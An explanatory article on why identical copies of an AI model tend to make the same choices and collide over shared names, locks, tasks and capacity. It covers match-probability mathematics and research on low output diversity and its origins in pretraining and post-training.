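# Collisions among identical AI model copies competing for shared resources

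## What does it mean for copies of a model to collide?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Developers often run several agents, called copies, on the same model at the same time. Each copy has its own instructions and history, and copies share no memory. Copies that face the same situation tend to make the same choice. They collide when more of them choose a resource than it can serve.

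A simple case comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic directed groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game. In an early version of the experiment, all 30 agents ran on the same model and came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a git branch named "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a named line of work in git, the system most programmers use to track and share changes to code, and a shared repository can hold only one branch under a given name. The name was sensible, since "MVP" stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version that works, and a game loop is the code that repeats to keep a game running.

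Anthropic saw the same tendency in three other experiments. In one, a "writer's workshop", agents wrote short fiction and criticised one another's work. They had no guidance on subject matter, but multiple agents in multiple runs titled their first submission "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half decided to build either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating the paths of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can compile its own source code. Although these agents could communicate, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

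The remaining case was an iterated (repeated) prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. The agents could communicate here too. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their total reward.

All four accounts are brief, and only the one about the branch name includes an exact count. Anthropic also reports no comparison with people or with a mixed group of models on the same tasks. The accounts are enough to illustrate the tendency, but measuring its size requires other experiments.

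### What copies share and what can differ

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of fixed parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights, and every copy uses the same ones. According to Anthropic, agents can differ in their context and scaffolding as well as in their underlying model.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model receives when it produces output. An agent's context includes its instructions, descriptions of its tools, any data it has fetched and the history of its messages and actions. Scaffolding is the ordinary software that gives the model its context, carries out its commands and restarts it when it stops.

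An agent makes a choice one token at a time. From the context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software randomly draws one token from this distribution (called sampling), adds it to the context, and repeats. When the tokens spell out a command, such as one to create a branch, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the context. Two copies with the same context therefore compute the same probabilities, and only the random draw can make them choose differently. If the model gives one token a probability of 95 percent, two copies will both draw it about 90 percent of the time.

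Once a single token differs, the two copies' contexts stay different. The copies may still make the same decision, since they can reason in different sentences and choose the same branch name.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each possible token a score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more likely the highest-scoring token is to be picked. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 2. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 88 percent. The match probability, which is the chance that two randomly chosen agents pick the same option, is then 79 percent for two copies. Halving the temperature raises the match probability to 96 percent, and doubling it lowers the match probability to 61 percent, which is still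 above the 50 percent expected if both tokens were equally likely.

At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so copies with the same context should give identical output. In practice the outputs differ a little. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as the physicist's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Thinking Machines traced the differences to the servers, where the number of requests handled together changes the order in which numbers are added, and so changes the rounding. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. This kind of variation would do little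 to prevent collisions, because a name chosen in the opening words of an answer would have been the same in every run.

Users cannot always adjust the temperature either. Anthropic's API reference gives a range from 0 to 1 for earlier Claude models, with 1 as the default. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the parameter, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Coordination and anti-coordination games

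The payoffs determine whether choosing alike helps or hurts. In a coordination game, players gain by choosing the same option, as when two agents must save their data in the same file format. In the table below, each cell gives the payoff to copy 1 and then to copy 2.

| Coordination | Copy 2 chooses A | Copy 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Copy 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

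In an anti-coordination game the players gain by choosing different options, as when two agents need separate branch names.

| Anti-coordination | Copy 2 chooses A | Copy 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 chooses A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Copy 1 chooses B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each of two copies independently picks A with probability p. They match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is each copy's expected payoff in the coordination game. In the anti-coordination game, the expected payoff is one minus that. If p is 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.5 in both games. If p is 0.9, it is 0.82 in the coordination game and 0.18 in the anti-coordination game. Copies that always pick A get 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, though they behave the same way in both. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, that two users who give the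 same message to the same deterministic algorithm get the best possible payoff in a coordination game and the worst possible in an anti-coordination game.

With more options, anti-coordination should be easier than coordination. A player who chooses among n options with equal probability matches the other player with probability 1/n, whatever the other does. With 100 possible names, choosing this way would avoid a clash 99% of the time. Anti-coordination is harder for copies because they do not choose evenly among the options.

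Ballestero and colleagues measured how unevenly models spread their answers across the valid options. In November 2025 they put 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a colour, to 16 language models, 50 times each, and compared the answers with those of 301 people. One version of the request asked only for a valid answer. A second promised a reward for matching another player's answer, and a third promised a reward for giving a different one. The table shows how often two independent answers agreed, with each model paired against itself.

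| Request | Copies of one model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 4% |

The models agreed far less when they were rewarded for giving different answers, but they still collided in about a quarter of pairings, even though the questions had many valid answers. The rate varied widely by model, from 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 percent for Gemma 3 27B, which hardly reacted to the changed rule. Some of the fall from 58 percent with the plain prompt to 27 percent with the reward for differing may come from extra thinking, because both reward prompts told the models to think thoroughly and the plain prompt did not. The contrast between 72 percent with the reward for matching and 27 percent with the reward for differing is cleaner, because those two prompts differed only in which outcome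 earned the reward.

On the ten models where temperature could be tested, the lowest setting raised agreement under all three requests and the highest lowered it, as expected, though the decrease was not statistically significant. Even at the highest setting, people were better at differing than the models were.

Results vary more among more recent models. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had pairs of copies play single rounds of several games without communication, and told each copy that its counterpart ran on the same model. They scored the results from −1 (the worst joint outcome) to +1 (the best), with zero representing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the anti-coordination table above, the equilibrium that treats both players alike is for each to flip a coin, and a score of −0.5 would mean colliding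 three times in four. Several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination but above zero in coordination. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two commercial models in the test, scored at least 0.86.

Some copies can therefore avoid colliding, but how they did so is less clear. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a capable model could use that difference to form a rule, such as Player 1 taking the first option. The 30 agents in Anthropic's game experiment may have had no equally convenient difference to use when they named their branches.

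### What copies can contend for

Name collisions are the mildest case. Only one agent can have a given branch name, username or file path, but any free name will work nearly as well, so an agent whose choice is taken can just pick another.

A lock is a marker that gives one program exclusive use of something, such as a file or a database record, until the program releases it. Locks are a harder case because the agents all need the same thing, and somebody has to wait. Game theorists call this structure chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each driver would rather the other swerved, and the worst outcome is that neither does.

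Copies can also collide over tasks, which can waste more work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. This worked while there were many separate bugs to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was in effect one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so the 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

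Capacity differs from these because it can serve several agents at once, but not all of them. A server that accepts 100 requests a second works well for 50 agents that send one each, but badly for 500. Delay grows with the number of users, a pattern that game theorists study as congestion games. Anthropic observed agents flooding a job queue in this way.

A strategy can also be scarce, if it becomes less useful as more agents adopt it. An investor who acts on a signal gains little if everyone else acts on it at the same moment. A swarm meant to produce a varied set of impressive projects gains less from its fifth ray tracer than from its first.

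In all these cases, a collision happens when too many agents choose the same thing. Contention is the waiting, retries, lost work or blocking that follows. How much contention a collision causes depends heavily on how the shared system handles it. If the system rejects the second claim at once, an agent loses a few seconds. If it accepts both claims and keeps only the later one, an agent can lose hours of work and may not find out.

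### Collisions and shared mistakes

Copies can also fail together without competing for anything. If 30 agents all misread the same instruction, they have made a shared mistake, which each would have made working alone. In a collision, every agent chooses well, and the only problem is that they have all chosen a resource of which there is just one. For example, "mvp-game-loop" was a good name for a branch, and each of Carlini's agents had correctly fixed a real bug.

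A collision differs from a shared mistake in that it would remain if all the agents switched together to another option. If 18 agents all rename their branches "core-game-loop", for example, the names still clash. Switching together would fix a shared mistake, provided the new option is right. Collisions therefore call for a way to make the agents differ, while shared mistakes call for a better answer or a second opinion from something that doesn't fail in the same way.

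By this test, the simultaneous defection in the prisoner's dilemma was closer to a shared mistake, because all the agents would have gained by switching to cooperation together, and none needed to act differently from the rest. Duplicating the ray tracer and compiler projects was a collision, at least if the swarm's operator wanted variety, but the similar failures along the way were shared mistakes. The repeated story title was neither, unless someone needed the titles to be unique.

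Anthropic attributes both shared mistakes and collisions to the same conformity, and is right that they have a common source. Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm or model, also covers both. In one of its standard examples, employers who screen candidates in the same way all make the mistake of rejecting the same good applicant. The employers would collide if they all made an offer to the same excellent applicant, who can accept only one job.

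Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds, and so different contexts, and presumably will not all be Claude models. Its 30 game-building agents started together on one project, which is close to the worst case. Anthropic still expects agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would, and there is some evidence that modest differences in context do not change this. Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment with 50 personas, telling each copy that it was playing for a person of a particular age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. The models' answers moved closer to the human pattern, but copies of the same model were still significantly worse than people at choosing differently from one another.

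## How likely are copies to pick the same option?

The chance of a collision depends on how many copies there are and how evenly they spread their choices. In the simplest case, N copies each choose one of K options, once and at the same time. They have the same context and therefore the same probability distribution, so each picks option 1 with probability p₁, option 2 with probability p₂, and so on. Each copy draws independently of the others.

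### Two copies

Two copies both pick option k with probability pₖ × pₖ. Adding this up over all the options gives the match probability:

M = p₁² + p₂² + … = Σ pₖ²

Suppose a model picks among four names with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The match probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36, compared with 0.25 if the four names were equally likely. The favourite name accounts for more than two-thirds of the matches. Replacing the last two names with 20 names of probability 0.01 each would lower the match probability only to 0.342, because rare names add little to the total.

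The effective number of options, 1/M, is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same rate of matches. In the example, it is 2.8 with four names and 2.9 with 22. Ecologists use the same measure for species diversity.

When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded different answers, copies matched 27 percent of the time, as if they were choosing at random among about 4 options. People matched 4 percent of the time, as if they were choosing among about 25.

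### Larger groups

With more than two copies, there are two extremes. All N copies pick the same option with probability

Σ pₖ^N

and all N pick different options with probability

N! × e_N(p)

Here e_N(p) is a sum with one term for every set of N different options, and each term is the product of the probabilities in that set. This product is the chance that the first copy takes the first option in the set, the second copy takes the second, and so on. The factor N! (N factorial, or N × (N − 1) × … × 1) is the number of ways to assign the N options to the N copies.

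If three copies each pick one of the four names above, there are four possible sets of three different names. Multiplying the probabilities within each set gives 0.015, 0.015, 0.005 and 0.003, which add up to 0.038. Each set can be matched to the copies in 3! = 6 ways, so the chance that all three copies differ is 6 × 0.038, or 23 percent. The chance that all three match is 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³ + 0.1³, or 15 percent. In the remaining 62 percent of cases, two copies pick the same name and the third picks a different one.

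The copies are most likely to all pick different options when the distribution is even. Suppose two options have unequal probabilities a and b, and the other probabilities are fixed. In e_N(p), the terms containing neither option don't depend on a or b, the terms containing just one of them together depend only on the sum a + b, and the terms containing both depend on the product a × b. Replacing a and b with their average keeps the sum the same and makes the product larger, so the chance that all the copies differ can only rise. This works for any unequal pair, so the chance is highest when all K probabilities are equal.

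At that maximum, the first copy can take anything, the second avoids it with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The chance that all N differ is therefore

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

This is the formula behind the birthday problem, which shows that in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. To keep the chance of a collision from rising, the number of options must grow roughly with the square of the number of copies, because the number of pairs that could collide grows at that rate.

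| Copies | Pairs | Equally likely options for a 50% chance of no collision | Equally likely options for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 17 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 69 | about 4,500 |
| 30 | 435 | 638 | about 43,300 |

When the distribution is uneven, the chance of any collision is at most the expected number of matching pairs, which is the number of pairs times M. Ten copies form 45 pairs, so with 1,000 effective options the chance of a collision is at most 4.5 percent.

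Dividing tasks is much harder than choosing names, because there are often only as many tasks as copies. The best chance that N copies take N different tasks is then N!/N^N, which is 1/2 for two copies, 2/9 for three and about 1 in 2,800 for ten. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) uses this probability as the baseline for agents that act at random.

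### Estimating the match probability from counts

Researchers rarely know a model's distribution over whole answers, so they estimate M from the answers themselves. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, use the Coordination Index, a measure from earlier experiments on people:

CI = Σ mₖ(mₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of agents in the sample and mₖ is the number that chose option k. The index is the chance that two different agents, picked at random from the sample, made the same choice. Subtracting one stops an agent from counting as a match with itself. If the agents choose independently from one distribution, the index equals M on average.

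Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised version, which averages 1 for an even random choice. In one set of questions, people who were simply asked to pick an option scored 1.20, meaning they matched about 20% more often than they would have by choosing evenly at random. A pooled sample from three of Meta's Llama models scored 2.21, more than twice the rate expected from even random choice.

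The index also applies to the branch names in Anthropic's game-building experiment, where 18 of 30 agents chose "mvp-game-loop". Those 18 agents form 153 of the 435 possible pairs. Anthropic does not report the other 12 names, so the index could be anywhere from 0.35 (153/435), if they were all different, to 0.50, if they were all the same. The effective number of options was therefore between 2.0 and 2.8, although the number of valid branch names is practically unlimited.

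By comparison, 30 agents equally likely to pick any name would need 638 names for a 50% chance of avoiding any repeat. Adding more names would not have helped the agents that shared a favourite. If each of the 30 picks the favourite with probability 0.6, the chance that at most one does is about 1 in 19 billion, so a repeat is almost certain even if all the others pick different names.

These figures come from a single run, which Anthropic presented as an example of conformity and which may be more extreme than most. With 30 independent draws, 18 picks of the favourite are consistent with a true probability of about 42 to 75 percent. At the low end, the match probability could be 0.18, equivalent to between five and six effective options, which is still far too few for 30 agents.

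### Limits on copies that share a distribution

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, use these formulas to derive limits on how well identical agents can divide a set of targets without communicating. Proposition 4.1 covers N agents that sample from the same distribution over K targets, where K is at least N. The chance that they all choose different targets is at most the value given by the birthday formula above, which is always less than 1. The chance that they all choose the same target can reach 1, because the distribution can put all its weight on one target.

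The first limit follows from the averaging argument, for which Yuan and colleagues cite Maclaurin's inequality, a standard result. The limit depends only on the number of agents and targets. As long as all copies sample from the same distribution, a better model, a better prompt or a higher temperature can bring them closer to the limit but not past it.

In the main test environment, two agents have to take eight targets, and if both choose the same one, neither gets it. On the first step, they choose different targets with probability at most 7/8. If they succeed, six targets remain and the limit falls to 5/6, then to 3/4 with four left and 1/2 with two. The chance of avoiding a collision on all four steps is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27 percent, even if the agents adjust their distribution after every step.

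That limit applies only to a perfect run. If a collision merely wastes a step, two agents that always chose uniformly at random among the remaining targets would need 5.7 steps on average, compared with eight for one agent working alone. Within the ten steps that Yuan and colleagues allow, the pair would finish about 98 percent of the time. All six existing prompting methods they tested finished less often than that, so most of those failures did not come from the limit in Proposition 4.1.

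### Copies with different distributions

A public role, such as "leader" or "follower", gives copies different contexts and can therefore give them different distributions. What matters is how much the distributions overlap. The usual measure is the total variation distance, δ. For two agents with distributions p and q, it is

δ = 1 − Σ min(pₖ, qₖ)

The sum adds the smaller of the two probabilities for each option. The overlap is 1 and δ is 0 if the distributions are identical, and δ is 1 if they have no option in common.

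Proposition 4.2 shows that the chance of independent agents all choosing different targets is at most 1 − (1 − δ)²/K, where δ is the smallest such distance between any two of them. The bound depends on the most similar pair because a single collision means the targets are not all different. The chance that all the agents choose the same target is at most 1 − δ, where δ is now the largest distance between any two. This bound uses the largest distance because the agents fail to agree if even one of them chooses a different target.

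The proof starts from the chance that two agents match, Σ pₖqₖ. Each term is at least the square of the smaller probability, and the smaller probabilities add up to 1 − δ. If K numbers have a fixed sum, their squares add up to the least when the numbers are equal, so the match probability is at least (1 − δ)²/K. Each term is also no more than the smaller probability, since the other one cannot exceed 1. For a pair, then,

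(1 − δ)²/K ≤ match probability ≤ 1 − δ

When δ is 0, the left-hand side is 1/K, which is the limit for two copies in Proposition 4.1. The right-hand side guarantees that the two agents choose differently with probability at least δ. With eight targets and a distance of 0.5, the two bounds only place the chance of choosing differently between 50 and 97 percent. It is exactly 50 percent if one agent always picks target A and the other picks A or B with equal probability.

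Yuan and colleagues estimated this distance from the first choices of two agents, labelled "leader" and "follower", in the task where they had to divide the targets. δ ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 under the six existing prompting methods. It was 0.78 under Yuan and colleagues' proposed method, which tells the agents to work out a division of labour from what they can all see. Such estimates tend to be too high when samples are small. Two agents that both chose evenly among eight targets would show a distance of about 0.2 after 50 episodes, just by chance. The labels may therefore have made little or no difference to the agents' choices where δ was lowest, but 0.78 is too large to be explained by chance.

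A larger distance δ between two agents helps them divide targets but makes it harder for them to meet at one. Perfect division requires a δ of 1 and perfect agreement requires a δ of 0, so no fixed δ suits both tasks.

### When exactly one copy should act

Sometimes the copies are deciding whether to act at all. If a server has crashed, for example, one agent should restart it and the rest should leave it alone. Suppose each of N copies acts with probability q. A particular copy acts alone with probability q(1 − q)^(N−1), and any of the N could be that copy, so the chance that exactly one acts is

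N × q × (1 − q)^(N−1)

The chance that exactly one copy acts is greatest when q is 1/N, so that one copy acts on average. That chance is then (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is 50 percent for two copies and 37.7 percent for 20, and approaches 1/e, or 36.8 percent, as the group grows. With 20 copies, there is a 36 percent chance that none acts and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. If the copies can see that an attempt failed and try again without penalty, they need fewer than three attempts on average.

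The size of the group therefore has little effect on the chance of success if the copies choose the right probability, but a poor choice can greatly reduce that chance. If each of 20 copies acts with probability 0.5, exactly one acts in about 1 of every 52,000 attempts. Copies that all conclude that someone should restart the server, and that they are well placed to do it, will do even worse. To choose the right probability, the copies also need to know roughly how many of them there are, though some error is tolerable. If 40 copies act as though there were 20, the chance that exactly one acts is still 27 percent.

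### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume independent draws, which sampling software provides if it uses separate random numbers for each request. But the agents in Anthropic's experiment shared a forum, so some may have seen the branch name before choosing it. If so, their choices were not independent, and the calculation above describes how concentrated the choices were but not the distribution each agent started with.

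Pooling data from different occasions can make copies look less likely to collide than they are. Suppose that every copy given one project brief chooses the name "engine" and every copy given another chooses "world". When the data from the two briefs are pooled, each name has a probability of 0.5 and the match probability appears to be 0.5, even though copies given the same brief always match.

Communication can also break independence in a helpful way. Patil and colleagues trained agents that shared one set of parameters to play the anti-coordination game with two players and two actions. On each turn, every agent drew a random number visible to the others, and these numbers determined the agents' ranks. With this ranking the agents chose different actions every time, while the methods without it succeeded about half the time. The limit in Proposition 4.1 did not apply because each agent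 knew its rank before acting, so the agents had different information. Such a scheme fails only if two agents draw the same number. If 30 agents each drew one of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 10 million.

The assumption of equal contexts holds best at the start of a task, when the copies have the same instructions and have not yet done anything. It weakens over repeated rounds, because copies that have acted differently have different histories. For example, *LoopBench* (2025) arranges language model agents in a ring, where each agent repeatedly chooses one of two colours and tries to differ from its neighbours. In each round, every agent receives a record of its own past colours and those of its neighbours. An agent that chose red last time and one that chose blue now have different contexts, which they can use to settle into different choices.

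A collision, however, does not create a difference between the agents. If every agent in the ring chooses red, they all have identical records and enter the next round with identical distributions. *LoopBench* also lets agents write short private notes to themselves, which may help to separate them because the notes can differ even when the colours are the same. Otherwise, they stay together until a random draw separates them. If the match probability stays at M in every round, the probability that two copies are still together after t rounds is M^t. After three rounds, this is about 5 percent with M at 0.36 and 73 percent with M at 0.9. At a temperature of 0, where M is 1, they may never separate.

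## How alike are one model's answers, and why?

The chance of a collision depends on how evenly a model spreads its choices, and researchers score that spread in several ways. The simplest is exact match, which counts two answers as the same only if they are the same word or string. It is the relevant score for branch names, usernames and file paths, because a shared system rejects a second claim only when the name is identical.

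Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers usually compare them with embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as vectors and compares their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated, but no particular score marks where two answers become the same choice.

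Researchers can also group answers that express the same idea, either with a clustering algorithm or by having a language model label each answer. Grouping suits tasks better than exact matching does, because two agents that each build a ray tracer have duplicated work even if their projects have different names.

### Exact matches

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), the largest exact-match test, gave 105 language models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", and asked for one word only. Each model answered each request eight times, in separate conversations at a requested temperature of 1. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees, "hammer" 95 percent of the tools and "rose" 92 percent of the flowers. The most common answer took at least 80 percent of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and its median share across categories was 58 percent. When models were asked just to pick a word,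 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

These shares pool all the models, so they partly reflect how alike different models are. But pooling can only spread answers out, so on average across models, two answers from the same model match at least as often as two answers from the pool. For trees, that means at least 0.95², or about 90 percent of the time.

Parikh also reports how many different answers each model gave in its eight runs. The table converts some of these counts into the lowest possible match rate, which assumes that each model spread its runs as evenly as possible across its answers. The true rates are probably higher.

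| Model | Average number of different answers in eight runs | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | at least 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.4 | at least 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 | at least 63% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.6 | at least 18% |
| Phi-4 | 5.0 | at least 10% |

People's answers varied more than the models' did. Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed members of categories for psychologists around 2004, using the students' first answers for 20 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 36 percent of the students' first answers and 69 percent of the models' answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is loose, because the students went on to list more items and the models gave only one.

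The favourites are hard to predict from how common a word is. The top answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked.

Avoiding the most common answer doesn't help much, because the second choice is concentrated too. Among condiments other than ketchup, 91 percent of the answers were mustard. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 percent of the answers were durian. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six models in a test that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, about a quarter of a model's output came from its own ten most frequent words. A copy that skips the obvious name to avoid a collision is therefore likely to collide with other copies on the next most obvious one.

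Passwords are a stricter test because a predictable password is weak even if nobody else has chosen it. The security company Irregular tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models for *Vibe Password Generation* and judged all their passwords weak. TechSpot reports that Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords in a batch of 50, and that 18 of the 50 were the same string. That string alone accounts for 153 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so at least one pair in eight matched. Fifty random passwords of normal length would almost never include a repeat.

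The password looked random, with digits, symbols and mixed capitals. An agent that makes up a random-looking suffix for a branch name may therefore avoid fewer collisions than expected. Similarly, each model tends to reuse certain names for fictional characters, such as Elara for Google's Gemma models, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026).

### Longer answers, and the need for a baseline

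Evidence on longer answers is more disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that real users sent to a chatbot, and chose 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 models and reported results for 25 in detail, sampling 50 responses per request from each at a temperature of 1. In 79 percent of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's responses to one request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

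Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy to beat, because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a language and a style, whoever writes them. A fairer baseline would be the similarity of two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

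Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this baseline from the responses of 43 of the original models. They separated the ideas once with a clustering algorithm and once with labels from Claude Fable 5. The median similarity between pairs of different ideas was 0.72 with the algorithm and 0.70 with the labels. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Same-request answers are therefore still more similar than the baseline, but by much less than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

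The reanalysis also covers the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described the responses as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found more than two clusters with every method. They did the same for eleven other topics, and none formed two clusters either. The newer models' labeled responses about time contained one dominant idea and many rare ones. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85 percent used the river. Of the original models' responses, 90 percent mentioned a river and only 3 percent mentioned weaving.

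This correction means collisions are more likely. Two equally common ideas would give a match probability of 50 percent, while a river in 85 percent of responses gives at least 72 percent. The many rare metaphors show that the models can produce alternatives, but they hardly change the match probability. But time was an unusually concentrated topic. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

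Neither group had human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would also mostly choose the river. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, partly fill this gap by using prompts from a public collection, each with answers written by several volunteers. They gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models, 50 times each. The table shows the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt.

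| Source of the two answers | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

One model's answers were more alike than those of a group of people in all 13 languages. The difference also appeared in a measure that doesn't use embeddings, the share of four-character sequences that two answers have in common. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, so Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters. The overlap was then 0.27 for one model and 0.13 for people.

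The comparison used only about three human answers per prompt, and it set one model against several people. That is the right comparison for a manager choosing between 30 copies of a model and 30 people. It would be an unfair test of whether a model is as creative as a person, because a person can't answer the same prompt 50 times without remembering the earlier answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection does not affect the evidence on names, because exact match has no threshold to dispute. If two copies both answer "oak", they have made the same choice, whatever the baseline. For longer outputs, such as project plans, an average similarity of 0.86 does not measure how often two copies would duplicate each other's work. To measure that, researchers would need labels for the projects themselves.

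### What the base model contributes

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and longest, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that most of an assistant's favourite answers are already in the base model before post-training, even though base models give more varied answers than assistants do. They asked three base models to complete the sentence "time is a…" and got varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, which made the text look like an assistant's reply. With that addition, 87 percent of the completions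 from Meta's Llama 3.1 compared time to a river. Thieves appeared in 85 percent of completions from OLMo 3, made by the Allen Institute for AI, and in 76 percent of those from Qwen3. The weights had not changed, so the favourites must already have been in them.

Parikh reached a similar conclusion by examining the probabilities directly. For each category, he took the few most popular answers across the 105 models and checked how several base models ranked them. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

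### Where post-training removes variety

The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Parikh tested published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from before and after each stage. The share of its answers that matched the favourite of the 105 models rose from 23 percent in the base model to 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 57 percent by the end of post-training. Part of the first increase comes from learning to answer the question at all. Fine-tuning raised the probability the model gave to the favourite, but the model ranked the favourite first in the same share of categories as before.

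Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 example answers, with a few metaphors added, to see what the examples can change. Adding one example of the metaphor the model already favoured raised that metaphor's share to between 48 and 92 percent of outputs, depending on the topic. Adding one example of an implausible metaphor, "time is a sandwich", had almost no effect, and the river remained the most common metaphor for time. The model needed between five and seven copies of an implausible example to learn it.

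Fine-tuning can also give a model a favourite answer that the base model lacked. OLMo's base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts to pick a word, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14 percent. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million training examples. In some of these, an imaginary software tool returned a random word, most often "serendipity". He treats this as a correlation, since nobody has retrained the model without those examples.

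The amount of diversity lost at each stage of post-training depends heavily on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. They measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of two outputs. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

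| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from the reasoning of just two other models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct model went through the same sequence of methods, but its examples came from more sources. It started its fine-tuning from the Think model and regained some of the variety that Think had lost.

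Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison with only correct outputs, 38 percent of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions. The diversity of the base model's outputs therefore overstates how many useful alternatives the copies had before post-training.

### Rewarding typical answers

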